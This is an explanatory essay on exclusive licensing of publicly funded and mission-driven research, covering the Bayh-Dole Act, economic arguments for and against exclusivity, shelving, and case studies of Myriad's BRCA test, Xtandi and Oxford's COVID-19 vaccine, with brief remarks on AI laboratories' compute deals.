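# Exclusive Licensing of Mission-Driven Research and Its Effect on Safety Incentives

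## Public missions, licences and the Bayh-Dole Act

An exclusive licence is a contract in which the owner of an invention, a text or a body of know-how lets one party use it and promises not to give the same rights to anyone else. American universities have licensed research results to companies on these terms for decades, mostly in medicine. More recently, AI laboratories with public missions have made similar deals with the cloud companies that supply their computers. These contracts determine who may see a result and who may build on it. In AI, the results include safety research, which aims to find, measure or reduce the harm that an AI system may do.

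A body with a public purpose may have a result, such as a molecule that kills a parasite in mice, but be unable to pay for the trials that would turn it into a medicine. A company can pay, but it fears that a rival will wait for the trials to succeed and then sell the same drug without having paid for them. So the company offers to develop the molecule if it alone may use it. Under this exclusive licence, the public body (the licensor) gives up the freedom to share the result, and the company (the licensee) develops it and usually pays a royalty on sales.

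Mission-driven research is funded to serve a stated public purpose. The money may come from a government grant, a university, a charity or a company bound to a mission, and its source determines who can act if a licence turns out badly. A university that takes a federal grant must meet the terms the government writes into it, and the government can enforce them. A charity, such as a patients' foundation that pays for drug research, must use its assets for its charitable purpose. In the United States, the state attorney general enforces that duty, and patients usually cannot sue.

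An AI company with a mission in its charter owes the public less that anyone can enforce. Anthropic and OpenAI have both become public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' returns. Under Delaware law, which governs both, only shareholders with a large enough holding can go to court over a neglected mission. (OpenAI is a mixed case, since a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board.)

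### What there is to license

A licence is permission to use something, so it is worth paying for only if the owner could otherwise forbid the use. Patent law gives the owner of an invention that power. The inventor applies to a patent office and describes the invention fully enough for a skilled reader to make and use it. If the office agrees that the invention is new, the owner can stop others from making, using or selling it until about twenty years after the filing date. The description becomes public. The US office publishes most applications eighteen months after filing, and every patent it grants.

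Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. It arises automatically when someone writes an article or a program, and it lets the author stop others from copying the text or code. Anyone may still read how a method works and write their own version.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The holder does not register or publish it. Protection can last indefinitely, but it ends when the information becomes public, and the holder has no claim against a rival who discovers it independently.

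Because patents must be published, researchers who are barred from using a patented invention can still read about it, learn from it and criticise it, whereas they may not know that a trade secret exists. Much of what an AI laboratory owns is secret, including its training methods and any model weights it has not released. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and no one can run or fully examine the model without them. Whether copyright protects weights is an open legal question, so laboratories rely mainly on secrecy to protect them.

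### What exclusivity covers

In an exclusive licence, the licensor promises not to grant further licences, so earlier ones can remain in force. *Exclusive Licenses* (Contreras, 2022), a law textbook chapter, illustrates this with a 1944 dispute over ice tray patents. Westinghouse already held a licence when General Motors obtained its own, but the court treated General Motors as an exclusive licensee because the owner had agreed not to add licensees or widen existing licences. However, the licensor needs to disclose earlier licensees. Another court struck down a 1955 exclusive licence to the name "Yo-Yo" because the owner, Duncan, had never properly cancelled a licence it gave to a different toy company in 1948.

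Few licences are exclusive for every purpose. The parties can limit exclusivity by field of use, territory or time. One firm might get exclusive rights to a gene patent for cancer drugs, while the owner stays free to license it for crops. An Italian wine producer might appoint one distributor for Australia and another for the United States. Some licensees get exclusivity for only the first six months or year, and others keep the licence but lose exclusivity if they miss sales targets or fail to move a drug towards approval.

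One of Contreras's sample clauses combines several of these limits. The licensee's rights to a patented chip are exclusive worldwide for a year, and after that they stay exclusive only in countries where its net revenue from the chip exceeded $10 million in the previous year.

The right to sublicense, which lets a licensee pass its rights on to others, matters particularly to a research body. A licensee with exclusive rights and the power to sublicense decides who else can use the technology, instead of the owner. Contreras charts the licensing of CRISPR-Cas9 gene editing, which by early 2017 had several tiers, with separate exclusive and non-exclusive licences for subfields of the technology.

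The other is the set of rights the owner keeps. In the strict sense, an exclusive licence shuts out the owner as well, so a university that wants its own scientists to keep using an invention has to reserve that right in the contract. Lawyers often call a licence "sole" if the owner may keep using the invention alongside a single licensee, and call licensees "co-exclusive" if the owner licenses a small named group. An exclusive licensee can also sue infringers, which Contreras counts among its most important rights. A researcher who uses the invention without permission may therefore face legal action from the company rather than the university.

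Other arrangements can look like an exclusive licence and give a company something quite different:

- An assignment transfers ownership itself. The former owner can no longer license the invention, and keeps only what the contract of sale promises it.
- An option gives a company a period in which it may take a licence if it chooses.
- A right of first refusal obliges the owner to let the holder match an outside offer before accepting it. Until such an offer arrives the holder has no right to use anything.
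- An equity stake is a share in a company. It brings a claim on profits and perhaps votes, with no permission to use the company's inventions.

A university that licenses technology to a start-up often takes equity as part of its payment. In AI, equity tends to go to the licensee instead, and the cloud company that receives the licence may also own part of the laboratory that grants it.

### What changed in 1980

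Federal money transformed American academic research after the Second World War. Non-defence spending on research and development rose from $2.2 billion in 1953 to $41.5 billion in 1980, according to the textbook chapter *Academic Technology Transfer* (Contreras, 2022). Some agencies claimed ownership of the resulting inventions, some left it with the grantee, and some had no stated rule.

Reformers cited an estimate that industry had licensed only 5% of the government's roughly 30,000 patents. That estimate covers only patents the government owned, and by then universities had kept a fair number of inventions themselves. From the 1960s the Defense Department and the Department of Health, Education and Welfare negotiated Institutional Patent Agreements with individual universities that let them patent and license their results without asking each time. Mowery and Ziedonis (2001), in *Numbers,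 Quality, and Entry*, trace the pressure for a statute partly to the late 1970s, when the health department began to question universities' use of exclusive licences and proposed to limit it.

The Bayh-Dole Act, named after Senators Birch Bayh and Bob Dole, became law on 12 December 1980, and its patent rules took effect on 1 July 1981, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. It replaced a patchwork of agreements with one rule. A university, another nonprofit or a small business that makes an invention with federal money may keep title to it and license it, including exclusively. Some of the aims Congress listed are in tension, since it wanted inventions to reach the market "without unduly encumbering future research and discovery".

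The university must report an invention to the funding agency, decide within two years whether to keep it, and then file for patents. If it fails at any of these steps, the government may take title. If the university keeps the invention, the government still receives a non-exclusive licence to use it without paying royalties. A nonprofit generally needs the agency's consent to assign its US rights, but not to license them.

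Under the Bayh-Dole Act, a university that licenses a federally funded invention must prefer small firms where that is feasible. It must also share royalties with the inventors and spend what remains, after expenses, on research or education. Stanford, for instance, gives 15% of net licence revenue to its licensing office and splits the rest equally between the inventors, their departments and the university.

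A company must agree to manufacture substantially in the United States only if it wants the exclusive right to use or sell the invention there. The agency can waive this condition, and Contreras notes that it often does.

The strongest safeguard on paper is march-in rights. An agency can require the university or its exclusive licensee to license others if nobody is taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use, or if a health or safety need remains unmet. Practical use includes making the benefits available "on reasonable terms", a phrase whose meaning is disputed. Critics of high drug prices read it as covering what patients pay, while UNeMed's *Section by Section Analysis of the Bayh Dole Act* (2026), from the University of Nebraska Medical Center's licensing arm, takes it to mean only the terms of the licence. The National Institutes of Health declined to use march-in rights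 in 2010, when patients petitioned over a shortage of the drug Fabrazyme.

The Act also protects universities less than many of them assumed. In 1988 the research company Cetus began working with Stanford on tests of AIDS drugs. Mark Holodniy, a new research fellow at Stanford, needed to learn PCR, a technique for copying DNA that Cetus had developed. He had already promised Stanford that he would "agree to assign" his inventions to it. Before letting him into its laboratory, Cetus made him sign a form that said, in the present tense, that he "does hereby assign" to Cetus whatever resulted from his access.

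Over nine months at Cetus, a visiting Stanford researcher devised a way to measure HIV in blood. Roche bought Cetus's PCR business in 1991 and turned the method into a test that hospitals use worldwide. Stanford sued in 2005, arguing that it had the better claim because a federal grant had helped pay for the work. The Supreme Court ruled against Stanford in 2011, holding that an invention belongs first to its inventor and that Bayh-Dole lets a university keep only the rights it already has. Stanford's claim failed because the researcher had signed a visitor's form assigning his rights to Cetus.

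The US Government Accountability Office counted about 50,000 inventions that recipients of federal money reported between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. The recipients kept title to about 56% of them and were still deciding on another 18%, according to msl.pages.dev's *The Law That Lets Universities Own Federally Funded Inventions*. The Act's duties do not apply to privately funded research, so the government has no licence or march-in right over the inventions of a charity funded by donations or an AI company funded by investors, unless the organisation also takes federal money.

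### Whether the Act caused the growth in university patenting

In 2002 *The Economist* called Bayh-Dole possibly the most inspired American law of the past half-century, and the raw counts are consistent with that praise. Mowery and Ziedonis report that the hundred universities with the largest research budgets received 196 US patents in 1979, 408 in 1984, 1,004 in 1989 and 1,486 in 1994. The number of universities with a licensing office rose from 25 in 1980 to 200 in 1990. Bigger budgets do not explain the rise in patents, because universities received 57 patents per billion dollars of research spending in 1975 and 96 in 1990, while the ratio for all US patenting fell from 780 to 429.

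To see whether the Act was responsible, Mowery and Ziedonis examined the University of California and Stanford, which both had active licensing programmes before 1980. They counted invention disclosures, the reports that researchers file with their university when they think they have invented something. Between 1975–1979 and 1984–1988, the annual average rose from 140 to 237 at California and from 74 to 149 at Stanford. But California's largest one-year jump came between 1978 and 1979, before the Act. Biomedical work drove much of the rise, growing from 33% of California's disclosures in the earlier period to 60% in the later one, and its share had started climbing in the mid-1970s. The two universities' most profitable licensed invention, the Cohen-Boyer method of splicing DNA, was disclosed in 1974, and a patent application was filed in 1978.

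Mowery and Ziedonis see a stronger sign of a Bayh-Dole effect at Stanford, where invention disclosures rose sharply between 1979 and 1980. Even that evidence is doubtful, because the Act became law in the last three weeks of 1980 and can explain the increase only if researchers acted in anticipation of it.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of Bayh-Dole from those of other changes in the same years. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a broad biotechnology patent in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, and in 1982 Congress's new appeals court for patent cases opened and soon began to favour patent holders.

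The study may also err in the opposite direction and understate the Act's effect, because one would expect the Act to matter least at California and Stanford, which were already doing what it allowed. The national count of patents rose only from 177 in 1974 to 196 in 1979, but patents take years to issue, so applications from the late 1970s would show up only after 1980.

The Act probably had its clearest effect on universities that had never patented before. Many of them began patenting after 1980, and their patents received fewer citations from later patents, across a narrower range of fields, than those of experienced universities. The licensing offices at the University of California and Stanford marketed more inventions after the Act, and a smaller share of their licences earned any income. Mowery and Ziedonis found only modest effects on what the two universities chose to study. On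 this evidence, Bayh-Dole was one of several causes of the growth in university patenting, and it did more to spread patenting across universities than to start it.

The Bayh-Dole Act still has active defenders and critics. In *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, Allen (2026) responds to a recent proposal that the government manage the research it funds like a venture fund, calling it a profoundly bad idea.

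### How common exclusive licences are

American universities and research institutes signed 9,507 licences and options in 2024 and spent $109.7 billion on research, according to *Driving the Innovation Economy* (2026) by AUTM, the association of university licensing officers. AUTM's annual survey is the main source of such figures. Deal-making grew again in 2025 while patenting fell, with foreign applications down by 40%, according to Ritti's *US university, research institution licensing stays strong amid patent retreat* (2026).

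For 2018, AUTM reported more than 5,400 non-exclusive agreements, 59% more than four years earlier. The number of exclusive agreements rose by just seven over the same period. TechNewsLit, a news site, put exclusive licences at between 2,000 and 2,200 a year since 2014. On those counts, a little under three in ten of these agreements were exclusive in 2018. The share is approximate because about 1,800 of that year's 9,350 agreements fall in neither count, and many of them are presumably options.

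By contrast, 97% of the licensing activity that Mowery, Thompson and Ziedonis (2014) studied at the University of California was exclusive. Their paper, *Does University Licensing Facilitate or Restrict the Flow of Knowledge*, traced the 11,341 inventions that the university's researchers reported between 1997 and 2007, which led to 2,035 US patents and 1,890 licences to those patents.

Most of the gap comes from what each source counts. The California data cover only patents, while AUTM's also include software, datasets and teaching materials, which a university can sell to many customers at once. The University of Kentucky, for example, licensed a program for managing nursing staff to fifteen hospitals. In AUTM's 2022 survey, the first to separate the categories, only about half of all licences were for patents. AUTM also counts co-exclusive licences as non-exclusive, which lowers its exclusive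 share a little. A licence that is exclusive in only one field or territory still counts as exclusive.

Licensing officers also told AUTM that exclusive deals had stopped growing partly because exclusivity costs the licensee more, some companies only want assurance that nobody will sue them, and a run of court decisions had made patents easier to challenge. These reasons don't suggest that exclusivity has become rare where a company must spend heavily to finish an invention. *Academic patent licenses* (Drivas, Lei and Wright, 2017) describes exclusive licensing as the dominant way academic inventions reach private firms. California is a single university system with a lot of biomedical research, so its 97% is probably near the top of the range for patents.

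### Compute

AI laboratories need a company's resources earlier than university chemists do. A chemist usually has the molecule before any licensee appears, because a grant has paid for the research, and the company then pays for the work that follows. A laboratory that builds large AI models cannot get its result without compute, the processing power that trains and runs them, and at the frontier it needs far more than research grants cover. It needs compute again to serve the model to users, to run experiments on it (including safety experiments) and to train the next one. The company with the data centres is therefore involved before the result exists and for as long as the laboratory keeps working. In a compute-for-IP deal, the laboratory gets computing power, or money to buy it, in exchange for rights to its models, products or methods, and those rights can cover things that nobody has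 made yet. The closest case in the history of Bayh-Dole is that of Holodniy, who got the use of Cetus's laboratory by signing over whatever he might invent as a result.

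## The case for exclusivity: inventions that nobody would otherwise develop

The main argument for exclusive licences is that the drug company's fear of rivals applies to university research in general. Most university results are far from usable, and turning one into a product is expensive and often fails. On this view, no firm will develop a university invention unless it alone may sell the result, because rivals can copy a success.

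Defenders of the Bayh-Dole Act point to the years before 1980, when the US government mostly offered non-exclusive licences to the inventions it owned and few were taken up. *The Bayh-Dole Act Turns 30* (2024) attributes this to the terms, since any competitor could later get the same licence without taking a risk similar to the first licensee's. The conclusion depends on every step of this argument, and each step holds better for some inventions than for others.

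### How far university inventions are from use

There is good evidence that most university inventions are unfinished when companies license them. In *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale*, Jensen and Thursby (2001) surveyed licensing officers at 135 US universities about fiscal years 1991 to 1995. The 62 universities that responded accounted for 70% of the licences that AUTM's members signed in that period. When the company signed the licence, 48% of the inventions were proofs of concept without a prototype, and another 29% had only a laboratory-scale prototype. Only 12% were ready for practical use, and most of those were software or laboratory reagents. The officers thought that 71% of the inventions would succeed only if the inventor kept working on them with the company.

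These figures are the officers' own estimates, because few universities kept records of how developed an invention was at signing. The officers also have some interest in showing that inventions need a licensing office. *Shirking, sharing risk and shelving* (Dechenaux, Thursby and Thursby, 2009) reports a separate survey of 112 firms that license university inventions. The firms said 40% of the inventions required the inventor's help, which is lower than the officers' estimate, but they agreed that at least three-quarters were no more than laboratory prototypes.

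Development is also risky. The same firms said that 46% of the university inventions they licensed failed, a little under half of those for purely technical reasons. Stanford puts the usual development time at 10 to 15 years. *OTL overview*, from the university's licensing office, counts three big winners among 10,000 inventions since 1970, and only 77 that had earned more than $1 million by 2014.

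### Paying the inventor for success

If a company needs the inventor's help, the contract has to give her a reason to provide it. Suppose she receives 40% of the university's licence income, the average share in Jensen and Thursby's survey, and the company pays a flat fee of 10. She gets 4 whether or not the product works, so she has no financial reason to leave her own research and help. The company can foresee this and does not sign. Now suppose the company instead pays a royalty that would bring the university 50 if the product sells, of which she would get 20. If her help raises the chance of success from zero to 0.5, she can expect to gain 10 by helping, and she will help if she would accept less than that for the work.

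Jensen and Thursby prove a general version of this. In their model, development does not happen unless the inventor's income depends on the licensee's output, through a royalty or a share in the company. Money for the inventor's laboratory is not enough on its own, because it arrives whether or not the product succeeds. Shares work better than royalties because a royalty raises the cost of each unit, so the company sells fewer.

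The proof assumes that inventors would rather do other work than development, which fits the officers' complaint that they struggled to keep productive researchers involved. The result still holds if inventors somewhat enjoy development work, as long as the help they would give unpaid is too little to make the project worth the company's money.

This argument for tying the inventor's pay to sales does not depend on exclusivity. Jensen and Thursby note in a footnote that, in their model, the university can license the invention without a patent because the company could not develop it alone. A rival would also need the inventor, so an inventor who works with only one company gives it some protection even without a legal monopoly. Relying on a single company can also be risky. Jensen and Thursby mention a Columbia University glaucoma treatment whose inventor and exclusive licensee seem to have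 disagreed about how to develop it.

### When exclusivity changes the decision

Suppose that a project has a 0.5 chance of success. A successful product is worth 200 to a firm that is the only seller, but only 50 to each of two sellers, because competition lowers the price. Under open licensing, a rival waits to see whether the product works and then enters the market. The developer's expected profit depends on the cost of development:

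| Development cost | Exclusive licence | Open licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 × 200 − 60 = 40 | 0.5 × 50 − 60 = −35 |
| 10 | 0.5 × 200 − 10 = 90 | 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 15 |

If development costs 60, the firm invests only if it has exclusive rights. If it costs 10, the firm invests either way, and exclusivity just deprives buyers of a second seller. With these payoffs, an exclusive licence changes the firm's decision only when development costs between 25 and 100. Above 100, the firm will not invest even as the sole seller.

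A firm's request for exclusivity is therefore weak evidence that the firm needs it. In the cheap project, the firm would earn 90 with an exclusive licence and 15 without one, so it will ask for exclusivity even though it would go ahead anyway. For inventions the government owns, Congress addressed this by letting agencies grant an exclusive licence only if it is a "reasonable and necessary incentive" to attract investment or otherwise promote the invention's use. According to Landslide's *Licensing Technology Developed with Public Funds* (2017), the government granted 981 non-exclusive and 455 exclusive licences in the first decade after the Act. Universities do not have to meet this test for the inventions they own. Kenney and Patton's *Reconsidering the Bayh-Dole Act* (2009) argues that university ownership is itself a poor arrangement and discusses alternatives, including putting inventions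 in the public domain or requiring non-exclusive licences.

The example also assumes that a rival can sell an equally good copy at once. If copying takes several years, the developer might earn 140 from a success instead of 50, and the project that costs 60 would have an expected profit of 10 without exclusive rights.

Copying is easiest where testing is the main expense, as it is for drugs, because another manufacturer can often make a proven molecule cheaply. In *A Market Test for Bayh–Dole Patents*, Ayres and Ouellette (2017) therefore find the argument for exclusivity convincing for pharmaceuticals, but not for inventions that firms would commercialise without it. Research managers seem to agree. In a survey that the National Academies describe, managers in other industries ranked university patents and licences below publications, conferences, consulting and informal contact with researchers,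 while pharmaceutical executives gave patents and licences more weight.

### Non-exclusive licences that worked

The best-known counterexample is the Cohen-Boyer method of splicing DNA, which was as unfinished as any invention in the survey. Its importance was clear from the start, but people involved thought commercial uses were decades away. Stanford, which managed the patents, licensed them non-exclusively to hundreds of companies, and the licenses brought in $255 million. The companies invested heavily without exclusive rights to the method because they could patent the products they made with it. The method was a research tool, something other researchers need for their own work, so a company could share it with competitors and still be the only seller of its drug.

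Critics of university patenting go further and argue that companies would have taken up the method if Stanford had published it without patenting it, and that the patents only added fees and negotiations. IPWatchdog's *Universities* (2018) disputes this and credits the patents' licensing with helping to start the US biotechnology industry. The dates favour the critics, because Genentech, the company Boyer co-founded in 1976, had made human insulin in bacteria by 1978, two years before the first Cohen-Boyer patent was issued. However, the case provides little evidence about inventions that are themselves the product, since a company that develops a particular molecule has nothing else to patent.

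Stanford reports that large pharmaceutical companies often license research tools non-exclusively, while small firms typically want exclusive licences. *The Effects of University Patenting and Licensing on Downstream R&D Investment* (2006) also describes non-exclusive licensing of university patents as common and lucrative, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that firms will not invest without exclusivity.

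Google is the defenders' best-known case outside medicine. When Larry Page and Sergey Brin were about to start their company, another firm asked Stanford for a non-exclusive licence to their search technology. The licensing officer refused because a competitor with the same rights could have damaged the start-up, according to Stanford OTL's *50th Anniversary Annual Report* (2020). Stanford later earned about $340 million from Google. Nobody can know whether Google would have survived a rival licensee, and a licensing office is more likely to retell refusals that turned out well.

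Case studies that include less famous inventions give more mixed support for exclusivity. Colyvas and colleagues followed eleven inventions from Columbia and Stanford in *How do university inventions get into practice?* (2002). Patents mattered most for early-stage inventions and least for those that companies could use off the shelf. The licensing offices' marketing helped mainly in fields where researchers had few links with industry. Eleven cases from two leading universities cannot show how often each situation arises, and they support the argument for exclusivity only for early-stage inventions.

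*The Impact of Intellectual Property Rights on Commercialization of University Research* (Corredoira, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2020) tested the argument on a much larger scale. It covered US public companies that did research and held patents between 1976 and 2007, and counted how often their patents cited university patents and university publications. It then measured two commercial results three years later: how investors valued the companies' new patents, and how much their research contributed to revenue growth. If patents help companies commercialise university research, citing more university patents should go with better results than citing more publications. The study found no statistically significant difference, and citing publications went with slightly better results on most measures.

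That result is weaker evidence against exclusivity than it first appears. Start-ups, which depend most on exclusive licences, are in the sample only if they went public. Some estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real difference. Every company in the study also patents its own inventions, and a firm that builds on a published university result can still get exclusive rights to the product it develops, as the Cohen-Boyer licensees did. The study therefore casts more doubt on the need for universities to hold patents than on the need for companies to have some protection.

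### The dispute over Bayh-Dole's record

In 1980, Congress relied on evidence that industry had licensed only a low share of government patents. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg argued in 1996 that this figure was misleading. Of about 28,000 patents, 17,632 belonged to the Defense Department, and she took most of these to be inventions that the department's contractors could have kept but did not want. Industry would have ignored such patents whatever the licence terms.

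Bremer, Allen and Latker counted the Defense Department's patents again in *The US Bayh-Dole Act and revisionism redux* (2009). They found that 7,046 came from the department's own employees, who had to hand over their inventions, and only 2,594 came from contractors between 1970 and 1976. The other 7,992 were older. The new count weakens Eisenberg's explanation, but the statistic is still weak, because inventions by defence employees are poor evidence of how companies would treat university research.

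Bremer and colleagues have better evidence from medicine. The Comptroller General told Congress that drug companies had not tested hundreds of compounds from university laboratories because they could not expect exclusive rights. A Senate committee found that no drug from research funded by the health department had reached the market before 1968, when the department began letting universities own their inventions, and that several did afterwards. A lack of exclusive rights does seem to have held back drugs, and the case for exclusivity is strongest for drugs for other reasons too.

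The economists David Mowery and Bhaven Sampat doubted how much credit the Act deserves for what followed. They showed that some universities that took up patenting in the 1970s had no Institutional Patent Agreement. Sampat wrote in 2002 that Congress had "little solid evidence" that university inventions were going unused, and that the Act's net effect on innovation remained unclear. He also thought the evidence did not justify major changes to the law. Bremer and colleagues reply that patent applications from research funded by the health department rose from 35 in 1970 to 118 in 1976, as the number of universities with agreements rose from 34 to 66. This suggests that ownership encourages universities to file patents, but it does not show whether the inventions became products.

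Defenders also cite large totals. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors include companies, published *Federal Tech-Transfer Law Pays Tremendous Dividends as Research Universities Spark Regional Economies* in 2025. It credits US universities with 141,000 patents, 18,000 start-ups and up to $1 trillion of GDP between 1996 and 2020, and traces more than 200 drugs and vaccines to the licensing that the Act enabled. Bremer and colleagues use figures from AUTM, including 4,350 new products between 1998 and 2006.

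These numbers show that university licensing is substantial, but not how much of it Bayh-Dole caused. They include products that would have reached the market anyway through publication or consulting, as well as inventions that the Act does not cover. In Jensen and Thursby's survey, 37% of the inventions came from research without federal funding. The numbers also combine exclusive and non-exclusive licences, so they cannot show what exclusivity added.

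Most of the people making these arguments have a stake in the answer. Most of the trustees named in AUTM's *Tomorrow's Technology Transfer* (2009) worked at universities, which collect the licence income. Bremer was patent counsel at the foundation that licenses the University of Wisconsin's inventions, Allen ran a consultancy and Latker worked for a patent law firm. Mowery and Sampat were university economists with no comparable interest in licensing. Defenders of exclusive licensing often cite a survey by Jensen and Thursby, who received funding from the Sloan Foundation and the National Bureau of Economic Research. Thursby also received support from a technology transfer programme at Purdue University.

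### Licensees that shelve the invention

An exclusive licence encourages a company to invest only if the company would make money by selling the product. A company that would make more money by leaving the invention undeveloped can use the licence to keep everyone else out, including other researchers. This is called shelving, and it is mainly a risk with exclusive licences, because under a non-exclusive licence the university can license another firm.

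Some companies shelve an invention without having planned to. Johns Hopkins University licensed an antibody to Becton Dickinson, which invested in it but later stopped developing therapies, so the antibody lost its value to the company. A competitor, CellPro, petitioned the National Institutes of Health in 1997 to take back the licence. Other companies may take a licence to block a product that would compete with their own. DuPont, for example, patented 200 substitutes for nylon. Dechenaux and colleagues model both kinds of shelving and ask which payments would prevent each.

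Suppose a company has licensed an invention and got it to work. The product would earn 200, and the company expected to spend another 40 to bring it to market, but it now learns that the cost will be 190. Going ahead would leave it only 10. If it keeps the licence and spends nothing more, there is still a one-in-ten chance that the product reaches the market anyway, which is worth 20 to the company. So it shelves the invention.

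An annual fee of 25 changes that decision, because keeping the licence now costs more than it is worth. The company gives it back, and the university can offer it to a firm that could still bring the product to market for 40. That firm would pay the fee, since it would have 135 left. A royalty would not have this effect, because a company that sells nothing pays no royalty.

The fee also has drawbacks. A company that knows it may have to return the licence will pay less for it at the start, and if it does return it, the university has to find a second licensee. In the model, the fee is worth charging only if companies seldom change their minds and a neglected invention has little chance of success.

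In the model, annual fees fall due only once the invention works, so they do not deter a company that never meant to develop it. A payment at signing can deter such a company. Suppose the first stage of development costs 30 and succeeds half the time. A company that means to develop the invention can then expect to earn 0.5 × (200 − 40) − 30 = 50, so the university can charge up to 50 at signing.

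Suppose also that two in ten interested companies are blockers. If a blocker declines the licence, the next company will be a developer with probability 0.8, and a developer succeeds half the time, so a competing product appears with probability 0.4. A blocker that would lose 100 to that product values the licence at 40 and will not pay the fee of 50. A blocker that would lose 200 values it at 80, so it will pay the fee and shelve the invention.

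At that point the university has to rely on taking the licence back, which works only if another company wants it. After a failed first attempt, a second company cannot tell whether the first licensee did nothing or the invention does not work. If two in ten companies are blockers, the chance that neglect explains the failure is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or one in three. The second company can expect to lose about 3, so it declines, and the threat to relicense puts no pressure on the first licensee. If four in ten are blockers, the chance rises to about 57% and the second company can expect to gain about 16. The threat to relicense is therefore more credible when blockers are common.

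Dechenaux and colleagues find that, when the threat is credible, the university does best to charge nothing at signing and rely on payments due once the invention works. An upfront fee would undermine the threat. A blocker that expected to lose the licence would not pay the fee, so only genuine developers would sign. A failure would then mean that the invention did not work, and no second company would want it. A blocker could therefore sign without expecting to lose the licence. Annual fees also need a credible threat, because they have no effect unless the university cancels the licence of a company that stops paying.

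The university survey suggests that licensing offices use some of these remedies without fully solving the problem. Unprompted, 19% of the officers said they charge annual fees to make licensees try to commercialise the invention. Another 18% had trouble with shelving despite their best efforts. One officer preferred an upfront fee when the licence would be hard to recover. Of the offices surveyed, 78% said that when they ended a licence, it was because the company had missed payments or development obligations.

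Dechenaux and colleagues conclude that well-designed contracts could make the government's march-in rights unnecessary. Their model assumes that a university suffers a loss whenever an invention fails to reach the market, which gives it a reason to act against a licensee that does nothing. In the survey, 92% of officers rated commercialisation as at least moderately important, but 98% said the same of revenue. An office that cares mostly about revenue has less reason to cancel the licence of a company that shelves an invention but keeps paying its fees.

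## Prices, supply and the public's power to intervene

A company that develops an invention under an exclusive licence may still charge more than patients can pay, or make too little for everyone who needs it. Access here means that the people the research was meant to help can get the product in time and at a price they or their insurers can afford. Whether scientists can use the invention in their own work is a separate matter.

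The effect of exclusivity is the difference between what happened and what would probably have happened under other terms. A high price does not prove that the licence reduced access, because the product might not exist without the licence. The effect varied widely across a genetic test, a cancer drug and a vaccine.

### Myriad and the breast cancer genes

In 1994 a team led by Myriad Genetics, a company co-founded by a University of Utah geneticist, identified BRCA1. Harmful variants of this gene greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Federal grants paid for some of the work, and government scientists took part in it. Myriad obtained exclusive rights to patents on BRCA1 and a second gene, BRCA2. It began selling a test in 1996 for about $2,400 and was charging more than $3,000 by 2009.

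Some university laboratories were already offering patients BRCA tests when Myriad began telling them to stop in the late 1990s. Myriad became in effect the only American seller of the full test. For *Effects of Patents and Licenses on the Provision of Clinical Genetic Testing Services* (2003), Cho and colleagues interviewed the directors of 122 US laboratories that did genetic tests. A quarter had stopped offering a test because of a patent or licence, and 53% had decided not to develop one for the same reason. BRCA testing was among the twelve tests affected.

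The survey measures what laboratories did, and a patient whose local laboratory stopped testing could still send a sample to Myriad. Many of the directors also belonged to the Association for Molecular Pathology, which later sued to overturn Myriad's patents, so they had an interest in the survey's result.

Because Myriad was the only seller of the test, patients could not get a second opinion. Walsh and colleagues (2006) studied 300 families with at least four cases of breast or ovarian cancer and a normal result from the commercial test. In 12% of these families, they found large deletions or duplications in the BRCA genes that the test had missed. Myriad released a broader test that year and sold it separately. If several companies had sold tests, one of them would probably have offered the broader one sooner.

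Exclusivity seems to have had less effect on price. Cook-Deegan and colleagues (2010) compared Myriad's test with tests for inherited colon cancer, which several laboratories sold, and found that prices were similar relative to the amount of DNA read. Myriad also spent money persuading insurers to pay, which a laboratory with many rivals has less reason to do.

In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that natural DNA cannot be patented merely because someone has isolated it. Competitors announced tests the same day, one of them for $995, and by 2015 a start-up was selling a test of 19 genes for $249. Sequencing machines had become much cheaper in those years, so the ruling explains only part of the drop in price.

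Exclusive rights probably did little to bring about Myriad's test. Several groups were racing to find the genes, a British team published BRCA2 in 1995, and university laboratories had shown they would offer testing without a monopoly. The test resembles a project whose development costs are low enough that a firm would undertake it without exclusive rights.

### Xtandi

Chemists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) invented Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug, with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Defense Department. The university licensed it to a small company, Medivation, which developed it with the Japanese firm Astellas. American regulators approved the drug in 2012. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Intellectual Property* (2026) that Xtandi could cost an uninsured patient as much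 as $178,000 a year. One campaigner told GAO that the drug cost some American patients around $190,000 in 2022, compared with $30,000 to $57,000 in other rich countries.

Exclusivity made the American price possible by keeping cheaper generic copies off the market. But the companies also sold Xtandi under patent in the countries where it cost less, so exclusivity cannot explain the difference in price. Governments there negotiate what they will pay, while American law barred Medicare, the public insurer for older people, from doing so until 2022. Medicare has since negotiated a price of about $7,000 a month, roughly half the list price, starting in January 2027.

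Without any exclusive rights, Medivation would probably not have paid for the trials. The realistic alternative was an exclusive licence with a price limit, but UCLA had a financial reason not to ask for a limit because its royalties rose with sales. In 2016 the university, the inventors and a research charity sold their royalty rights for $1.14 billion.

### Oxford's vaccine

Governments and charities paid for nearly all the research behind the University of Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine. Early in the pandemic, the university said it would normally offer non-exclusive, royalty-free licences, but on 30 April 2020 it announced a partnership with AstraZeneca, which received exclusive worldwide rights. In return, the company agreed to access terms, promising to sell the vaccine at no profit during the pandemic, and permanently in low- and middle-income countries.

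AstraZeneca then sublicensed production to manufacturers around the world. In June 2020 it reached a deal with the Serum Institute of India to supply a billion doses to poorer countries. Britain authorised the vaccine on 30 December 2020, and by November 2021 the company and its partners had supplied about two billion doses. The European Union paid about €1.78 a dose, a small fraction of what it paid for Pfizer's vaccine.

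The terms were weaker in other respects. South Africa paid the Serum Institute $5.25 a dose, more than double the European price. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2020 that a contract with a Brazilian manufacturer set the end of the pandemic at 1 July 2021 unless AstraZeneca, acting in good faith, decided that the pandemic was continuing. The company began taking a modest profit on new orders in November 2021.

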